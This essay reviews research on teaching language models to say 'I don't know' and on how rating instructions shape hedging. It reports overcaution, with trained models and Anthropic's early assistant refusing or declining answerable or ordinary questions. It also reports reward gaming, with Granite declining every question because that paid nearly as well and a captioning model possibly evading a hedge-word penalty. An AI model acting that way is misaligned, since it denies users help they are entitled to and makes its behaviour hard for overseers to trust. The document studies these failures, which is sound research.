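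Some wrong answers may be much harder than others for a model to learn to withhold. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, distinguish two kinds. A model that has learned little about a person named Brenda Johnston may still complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with a plausible guess, such as Portland. They call this an unassociated hallucination, because the answer has little to do with the person. A model that has learned a lot about Barack Obama may give his birthplace as Chicago instead of Honolulu, an associated hallucination, because he and Chicago often appear together in its training data.

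The researchers had Llama 3 complete 12,293 such statements, and it got 3,506 right. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the flow of information inside the model from the subject's name to the words that followed, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the hallucination as associated. This gave them 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

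They then compared the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text. The model retrieves stored information about the subject both when it answers correctly and when it produces an associated hallucination, and the hidden states in these two cases largely overlap. The hidden states for unassociated hallucinations form a more distinct cluster. A simple classifier that used the hidden states to tell hallucinations from correct answers scored 0.93 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.69 on associated ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

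This predicts that a model will learn to decline only when it has little to retrieve. To test this, Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 hallucinations of one kind, replacing each hallucination with one of ten refusal templates. The model declined 82% of new questions when trained and tested on unassociated hallucinations, but only 33% when trained and tested on associated ones.

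The first of these models also declined to answer 28% of the associated questions and 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. With 200 questions in each group, these rates are effectively the same. The model had learned to decline when it lacked information about the subject, but this didn't help it detect wrong answers caused by a familiar subject.

A model could produce a similar pattern, and do fairly well, with the much simpler rule of declining questions about obscure subjects. The number of Wikipedia page views for a subject, with no information from inside the model, separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with a score of 0.87. For associated hallucinations, the score was 0.48, no better than chance. Cheang and colleagues did not check whether their fine-tuned model used this shortcut. They also tested only short factual statements, so the result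 may not carry over to conversation.

### When declining pays

Reinforcement learning lets researchers set the penalty for a wrong answer directly. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and an adjustable reward r for "I don't know".

Suppose the model's answer has a probability p of being correct. Answering then earns an average of p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1 points, while declining earns r. Declining pays when r is greater than 2p − 1, which means when

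p < (1 + r) / 2.

With r = 0, a model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. With r = 0.3, it should answer only if it has at least a 65% chance of being right.

The researchers trained IBM's Granite (2 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion) on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each question had four answers plus "I don't know", and the researchers prompted the models to choose that option unless they were certain. Before training, and without the extra option, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen3 67.5%. The last two columns show the shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined after training.

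| Reward for "I don't know" | Declining pays if the chance of being right is below | Granite | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0.0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0.0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0% / 0.0% / 100.0% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

Neither model declined to answer in the top row. This makes sense, because a random guess among four answers has a 25% chance of being right, and declining could never earn more than guessing.

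Qwen3 learned, to some extent, to decline questions it would have answered wrongly. With a reward of 0.3, it declined 41% of the questions, which avoided 22 percentage points of wrong answers and lost just under 20 points of correct ones. Declining the same share at random would have avoided about 13 points of wrong answers and lost about 28 points of correct ones.

At the same reward, Granite declined every question, earning 0.3 points for each. If it had behaved as it did with a reward of 0, it would have earned slightly more (0.15 − 0.06 + 0.78 × 0.3 ≈ 0.32). The difference is small, and the test had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could be off by as much as 10 points. Still, the result illustrates the risk of a generous reward for "I don't know", since always declining earns almost as much as careful judgement and is far easier to learn.

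### When the instruction is missing

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model already sometimes produces. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" to 0.03% of a set of open-ended math problems. After training with the reward alone, here set at −0.25, it declined none of them.

Jha and colleagues tried to solve this by first fine-tuning the model on data in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, the model answered 35% of the math problems correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 39%. Without the first step, the model had answered 66% correctly and got 34% wrong. Teaching it to decline therefore reduced wrong answers by 8 percentage points but also reduced correct answers by 31, although the different rewards make the comparison imperfect.

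Fine-tuning the model to say "I don't know" only on questions it had got wrong led to 21.3% correct and 33.7% wrong answers, although this should have worked better than the random replacements. Jha and colleagues attribute the result to the amount of "I don't know", which made up about 60% of the model's answers after this step, compared with about 30% with the random replacements. If they are right, too many admissions of ignorance can harm a model even when each one is justified, and FaithDial's fallback replies might have the same effect.

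The instruction in the prompt also matters. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar system with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Declining therefore has the higher expected reward only if the chance of being right is below 10%. In the main experiments, this training led the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to decline as many as 78.1% of unanswerable math problems, up from 5.5%. Models quickly learned to decline. Within the first 40 training steps, one model's hallucination rate on TriviaQA had dropped sharply, while its accuracy had barely improved.

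In the separate experiment described earlier, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero when the test prompts omitted the instruction to say "I don't know". The researchers conclude that the model had learned to decline only when instructed to, and they advise developers to include the instruction in a system's standing prompt.

Granite's failure on the math problems suggests that the zero could reflect too little practice rather than a failure to generalize. If the model almost never said "I don't know" on the half of its training prompts that lacked the instruction, it was hardly ever rewarded for doing so there. The researchers do not report how often the model declined on those prompts, so either explanation is possible.

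### Labels from inside the model

Another attempted fix is to improve the labels. The standard method labels a lucky guess as knowledge and a badly formatted correct answer as ignorance. To avoid these errors, An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's hidden states whether the model would answer a question correctly. They used the probe to label new questions, kept the 25% with its most confident predictions, and fine-tuned the model on those.

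They measured success with a score from 0 to 100 that reflects how well a model still answers questions it knew and declines those it didn't. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 scored 77.1 with this method and 74.4 with the standard recipe. The gain was larger on datasets the model had not trained on, such as Natural Questions, where the score rose from 58.7 to 64.0. Using the probe's labels without discarding the doubtful questions gave 75.7 on TriviaQA and 62.5 on Natural Questions, so both the labels and the discarding helped.

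An and colleagues also tested their models on questions accompanied by documents that contained the answer, a setup much closer to CHARP. With a few examples in its prompt and no abstention training, the original model answered 71.2% correctly and 28.8% wrongly. After training with the standard recipe, it answered 61.0% correctly and 11.8% wrongly, so it declined the remaining 27%. With the better-scoring version of the new method, it answered 55.8% correctly and 9.2% wrongly, and declined 35%.

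The documents always contained the answer, so all these admissions were false in CHARP's sense. An and colleagues reasonably count an admission as justified if the original model had answered the question wrongly. But correct answers fell by 10 and 15 percentage points, so many of the admissions probably replaced correct answers. The models had learned to say "I don't know" on trivia questions without documents, and they also said it on a task that only required reading.

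The method also depends on the model's hidden states. According to Cheang and colleagues, these reflect whether the model is retrieving stored information more than whether its answer is true. The probe may therefore classify associated hallucinations as knowledge. An and colleagues did not test for this error. They acknowledge that over-abstention remains a problem.

### Requiring the model to name what is missing

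A model can repeat "I don't know" without understanding the question, but naming what the question lacks is hard without reading it. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) built a reward on this idea in *Abstain-R1*. One of their examples defines a number x by an equation and then asks for the value of x² + y, which no one can find because y is never defined.

For an unanswerable question, the model received 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it also identified the missing information. A second language model judged whether it had done so by comparing the first model's explanation with a reference explanation. For an answerable question, the model received 1 point for a correct answer and lost 1 point for saying "I don't know".

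They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 4,600 worked examples before applying these rewards. The resulting model, Abstain-R1, improved greatly on unanswerable questions.

| | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined and named what was missing | Answerable: wrongly declined | Answerable: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| The same, with five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
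| Fine-tuning only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Abstain-R1 without the penalty | 82.4% | 63.8% | 36.2% | 46.1% |

Without the penalty for needless admissions of ignorance, the model wrongly declined more than a third of the answerable questions. FaithDial's training has no direct equivalent, because it teaches the model to imitate human replies and penalizes a false claim of ignorance no more than any other equally unlikely reply.

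When Liang and colleagues removed the reward for naming the missing information, the share of cases in which the model named it fell only from 55.1% to 50.2%. Most of the model's ability to do this came from the worked examples. Putting five examples in a prompt, only one of them unanswerable, also produced most of the improvement without any training. So the original model could already identify what was missing in many questions but did not mention it.

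After admitting ignorance, a FaithDial fallback reply can add any fact from the snippet, but an Abstain-R1 reply has to justify the admission. The justification makes false admissions easier to detect, since a user who reads, for example, that y is undefined can check whether it is.

### An independent test

Researchers who develop these methods usually also choose the tests for them. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) instead compared three models trained to abstain with 27 general-purpose ones. Its benchmark has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft. The models received passages from the game's wiki as of March 31, 2025, and the unanswerable questions were about things the wiki documented only after that date. One question was how much protection copper horse armor gives, but the retrieved pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond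 armor.

A correct reply admits that the information is missing. Some models instead claimed, without any basis, that copper horse armor did not exist, and Thakur and colleagues did not count this as admitting ignorance. They tested many of the general-purpose models both with and without extended reasoning before the answer, for a total of 40 configurations.

| | Unanswerable: admitted ignorance | Answerable: attempted |
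|---|---|---|
| Average of the 40 general-purpose configurations | 56.4% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, with reasoning | 15.6% | 99.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 83.3% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 87.7% | 78.7% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% |

The general-purpose models seldom declined an answerable question. Their usual mistake was to answer or deny the premise when they should have admitted ignorance. Neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at admitting ignorance. The pattern in models fine-tuned on FaithDial is therefore not typical of recent models, at least when they receive relevant passages and instructions on how to decline.

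Abstain-R1 and two versions of Trust-Align, all trained to abstain, admitted ignorance more often than the models they were based on but attempted fewer of the answerable questions. For Trust-Align 3B, the share of unanswerable questions on which it admitted ignorance rose from 35.7% to 89.3%. It attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, and since a declined question scores zero, its accuracy could not exceed that figure. Qwen3 4B, a general-purpose model of similar size, scored 60.1% without reasoning.

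Thakur and colleagues describe the result as movement along a frontier. For any given share of answerable questions attempted, the frontier is the highest rate of admitting ignorance that any general-purpose configuration achieved while attempting at least that share. The abstention-trained models landed on or near it, so their training made them more cautious but left them with about the same trade-off as the best general-purpose configurations. Trust-Align 3B did worse than that. Gemini 2.5 Flash admitted ignorance almost as often and attempted 35 percentage points more of the answerable questions, although the two models differ in size.

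The comparison is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align, which was trained to answer only from the retrieved documents and to decline otherwise, while DeclineCraft also allows models to use what they learned in training. But the search system found the passage with the needed fact for 91% of the answerable questions, so a model that followed Trust-Align's stricter rule perfectly should still have attempted about that many. Thakur and colleagues also found that general-purpose models declined many answerable questions when a prompt restricted them to the supplied text. The stricter rule may therefore be enough by itself to make models decline too often, even when the text contains the answer.

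## Rating instructions, preference data and learned hedging

FaithDial's workers wrote the replies that models then imitated. Instructions can also influence a model through people who only judge replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare replies to the same message, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters follow instructions to favor modest answers, the reward model may learn to give higher scores to modest wording.

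### How a slight preference can grow

A reward model gives each reply y to a message x a score r(x, y). Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, write out the usual training loss for a pair of replies:

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here y_c is the reply the rater chose and y_r is the one they rejected. The value of σ is the predicted probability that a rater makes this choice. The formula has no term for the rater's reason, so any wording that is more common in chosen replies can raise the score.

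Suppose raters compare pairs of replies that differ only in an opening hedge, and choose the hedged one 60% of the time. A reward model's loss on these pairs is lowest when it scores the hedged reply log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points higher. A model that imitated the chosen replies would hedge about 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model to maximize the score, which is higher for the hedged reply in every pair.

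Developers usually limit this effect by penalizing the model for moving away from its original behavior. With a penalty of strength β, the optimal odds of hedging are the original odds multiplied by e^(0.41/β). If the model first hedged in 10% of its replies and β is 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold and it ends up hedging in 87% of them. If raters had preferred the plain reply 60% of the time, the same calculation would reduce hedging to 0.2%. Real pairs of replies differ in many ways and training may stop early, but a mild preference among raters can greatly change how often the model hedges.

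### Over-hedging in InstructGPT

OpenAI used this method to create InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that the model sometimes hedged too much. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict this and listed factors such as the cannonball's weight. It mentioned only at the end that the pumpkin might be obliterated, although the researchers thought the pumpkin would most likely explode.

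The researchers suspect this hedging arises partly because they told labelers to reward epistemic humility, or openness about the limits of one's knowledge. Labelers may therefore have favored hedged replies, and the reward model may have learned to do the same.

Ouyang and colleagues did not test this explanation or count how often the model hedged. The instructions in the paper are for the final evaluations, not for training, and don't include the rule about humility. One example in the instructions discourages hedging. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the reply should reject the false premise instead of saying "It's not totally clear".

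The hedging could also have come from an earlier stage. Before using any ratings, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on replies that labelers had written. If those replies were full of hedges, the model could have learned to hedge by imitating them, as with FaithDial. Measuring hedging before and after reinforcement learning would help separate the two causes.

Another InstructGPT reply closely resembles a FaithDial fallback reply. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model began, "There is no clear answer to this question, but", then described theories from unnamed experts. The researchers present this as a failure to reject a false premise, but it also shows that a reply can sound humble while inventing its content.

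### Evasive replies at Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic described how it collected ratings in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowd workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. For one dataset, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one.

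The researchers largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. Workers who don't check the facts have to judge honesty largely by how a reply sounds.

Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) acknowledged in *Constitutional AI* that the resulting assistant was often evasive. It refused many controversial questions, and one objectionable message could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation. They concluded that the workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful messages. "I can't answer that" contains nothing harmful, so a worker judging only harm has good reason to prefer it. Like FaithDial's workers, these workers could follow their instructions carefully and still teach the model a bad habit.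 Bai and colleagues add that continuing each conversation from the more harmful reply may also have contributed.

Workers in new comparison tests were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness ratings still scored as more harmless than one trained only to be helpful, but by much less than in earlier tests. Its harmlessness score also fell late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive.

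The new rule may well have changed what workers rewarded, but the workers and the models had changed too. Most of the earlier workers came from Mechanical Turk and Upwork, while the new ones came from Surge AI. The researchers used the new rule only for testing, so the results don't show how a model trained on ratings collected under it would behave.

For training, Bai and colleagues replaced the human ratings of harm with those of a language model, which compared replies using written principles. The resulting assistant was almost never evasive. With too much training, however, it could start telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most of its replies to provocative messages. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreactions seemed to help, though the researchers judged this only by reading the replies.

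Anthropic's experience is evidence that rating rules can teach a model stock replies. It is weaker evidence that they can teach hedging, because a model that says "I can't answer that" is refusing to discuss a topic, not expressing uncertainty about a fact.

### Evidence that raters penalize hedges

Others believe that human ratings make models hedge too little. DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that raters penalize admissions of uncertainty and so teach models to sound confident, but offers no new measurements.

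In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) distinguish strengtheners, such as "I'm 100% certain", from weakeners, such as "I'm not sure, maybe". They had a publicly available reward model score replies to questions about capital cities, using 30 common phrasings, and counted strengtheners and weakeners in four datasets used to train that model. In a separate experiment, they showed 25 people a question and only the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up.

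| Wording | Average reward score | Share of rejected texts | Share of chosen texts | People who would rely on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | – | – | Nearly 90% |
| Strengthener | 0.82 | 2.95% | 2.72% | Nearly 90% |
| Weakener | −1.86 | 5.02% | 4.47% | About 10% |

The reward model scored plain statements 5.89 points higher than weakened ones. By the formula above, this predicts that raters would choose the plain statement 99.7% of the time. The training data show a much milder tendency, with raters preferring weakened texts 9% less often than plain ones. The reward model may have amplified its raters' preference, but the test also used very short replies to questions with one known answer, where hedging has little benefit.

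The counts don't prove that raters disliked hedging itself. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models multiple-choice questions, answers with strengtheners were correct 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with weakeners. If hedged texts in the rating datasets were also less accurate, raters who cared only about accuracy would have rejected them more often. One of the four datasets is called "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", so some of the preferences may not have come from people.

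The language models showed a similar pattern. The original GPT-3 and a version with ordinary fine-tuning both used more weakeners than strengtheners, but a version trained with human feedback used more strengtheners than weakeners. A before-and-after comparison like this would have helped with InstructGPT, although this one involved later models and multiple-choice questions.

The researchers also tested how people respond to misplaced hedges and misplaced confidence. Participants played 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI helper and learned after each round whether they had been right to rely on it. When the helper hedged on five correct answers in the first 20 rounds, participants made the right choice 66% of the time in those five rounds and 98% of the time later. When it sounded certain about five wrong answers instead, they made the right choice 76% of the time in those five rounds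 and 86% of the time later. Misplaced hedging did more harm at first in this game, but people recovered from it more fully.

### Why the findings can both be true

OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to reward humility, while the workers who rated Anthropic's dataset, one of those Zhou and colleagues studied, mostly used their own judgement. Anthropic's researchers blamed that dataset's ratings for evasive replies, yet it was part of a collection in which the chosen texts contained fewer weakeners. Both findings can hold because a worker can prefer a refusal on a dangerous subject but a confident answer to a simple factual question, such as the name of a capital city.

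The hedges also differed. InstructGPT's reply about the pumpkin explains at length why the result is hard to predict, which may look thoughtful to a rater, while "I'm not sure, maybe" before the name of a city looks unhelpful. Raters might reward the first kind of hedge and penalize the second. A search for common weakeners could also miss much of the hedging in the pumpkin reply.

The earlier calculation suggests that the raters' underlying preferences needn't be far apart either. A model could learn to hedge almost always if raters choose hedged replies 60% of the time, and almost never if they choose them 40% of the time.

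### An accidental test of hedge sensitivity

Puri and Prakash found that a small set of preferences can change how strongly a reward model's scores are related to hedging. They were mainly studying reward models that learn to favor harmful advice. As a control, they trained one on 1,000 pairs of sound medical replies, labeling the politer reply in each pair as preferred. They had not matched the pairs for hedging, and the preferred replies contained 37% more hedge words.

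They then compared the difference in the reward model's scores with the difference in the number of hedges for 799 new pairs. The correlation was 0.07 before this training and 0.26 after it, which is still fairly weak.

The extra hedges may not be why the replies were preferred. The preferred replies were also 29% longer, and 41% of the pairs had an exclamation mark only in the preferred reply. Adjusting for length removes most of the difference in hedging, leaving about 4.4 hedges per 100 tokens in the preferred replies and 4.1 in the others. In the researchers' published example, a pair about afternoon headaches, the rejected reply is the one full of words such as "might" and "generally".

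A better test would use pairs that differed only in their hedges. This experiment also had no human raters, so it can't show whether instructions change ratings. Because the researchers did not use the reward model to train a language model, they also can't tell whether the greater sensitivity leads to more hedging.

### Penalizing hedges directly

Some developers now penalize hedging in the reward. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes training a model to write long image captions. Another AI model judges each caption by comparing it with a reference caption and checking the differences against the image. A caption could avoid a clear error by saying "possibly a dog" or "red or orange", so the judge is instructed to count a hedge as an error when the image makes the answer clear.

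The researchers also added a penalty that doesn't depend on the judge. A program counts hedging phrases and allows one for every 90 words. For n hedges and a quota of q, it multiplies the reward by

e^(−0.1 × max(0, n − q)).

Each hedge over the quota multiplies the reward by about 0.905. A 250-word caption has a quota of two hedges, so a caption of that length with five hedges keeps about 74% of its reward.

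Hedging phrases made up 1.75% of the words without this penalty and 0.89% with it, or about 4.4 and 2.2 per 250-word caption. The second figure is close to the quota, so the model seems to have learned roughly how much it could hedge without being penalized. The judge's instruction alone had not kept hedging that low. Without a figure from before this training, we can't tell whether the reward had encouraged hedging or the model already hedged that much.

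The captions had about the same number of hallucinated claims with the penalty (1.52) as without it (1.60), and about the same number of missing facts (0.80 and 0.76). The model could apparently drop half its hedges without making more mistakes. But the researchers measured hedging with the same list of phrases they used for the penalty, so a model that switched to other phrases would appear to hedge less. They acknowledge that models may hedge in ways the list doesn't catch.

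A quota also treats justified and unjustified hedges alike, although a caption of a blurry photograph may need five hedges and a caption of a clear one may need none. The judge's instruction distinguishes justified hedges from unjustified ones, but the program does not. A model can learn to avoid certain words as well as to add them, and learning to avoid them is the reverse of the problem that Ouyang and colleagues suspected.

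### Changing only the rating instructions

None of these studies changed only the instructions to raters and then measured hedging in the trained model. Researchers could do this by giving the same pairs of replies to two randomly assigned groups of raters. Only one group's instructions would include a sentence about rewarding epistemic humility. They would then train a reward model on each group's ratings and use each reward model to train a copy of the same language model.

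Some of the pairs should contain the same answer with and without a hedge, so that the wording doesn't depend on the quality of the answer. The final test should include questions with clear answers, such as the one about the pumpkin, and questions the model can't answer, to show whether the model learned from the humility instruction when to hedge or only how to phrase a hedge.

A third group of raters could follow a more precise rule, rewarding hedges when the answer is uncertain and penalizing them when it is clear. These raters would need a way to check the answers. Otherwise, they would again have to judge replies by how they sound.

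An AI judge would make the experiment much cheaper, since researchers would only have to change a sentence in its prompt. Bai and colleagues did something similar when they rewrote their principles, but they were trying to reduce overreactions and did not measure the result. Testing the explanation for InstructGPT would still require human raters, because an AI judge may apply a rule more consistently than people do.
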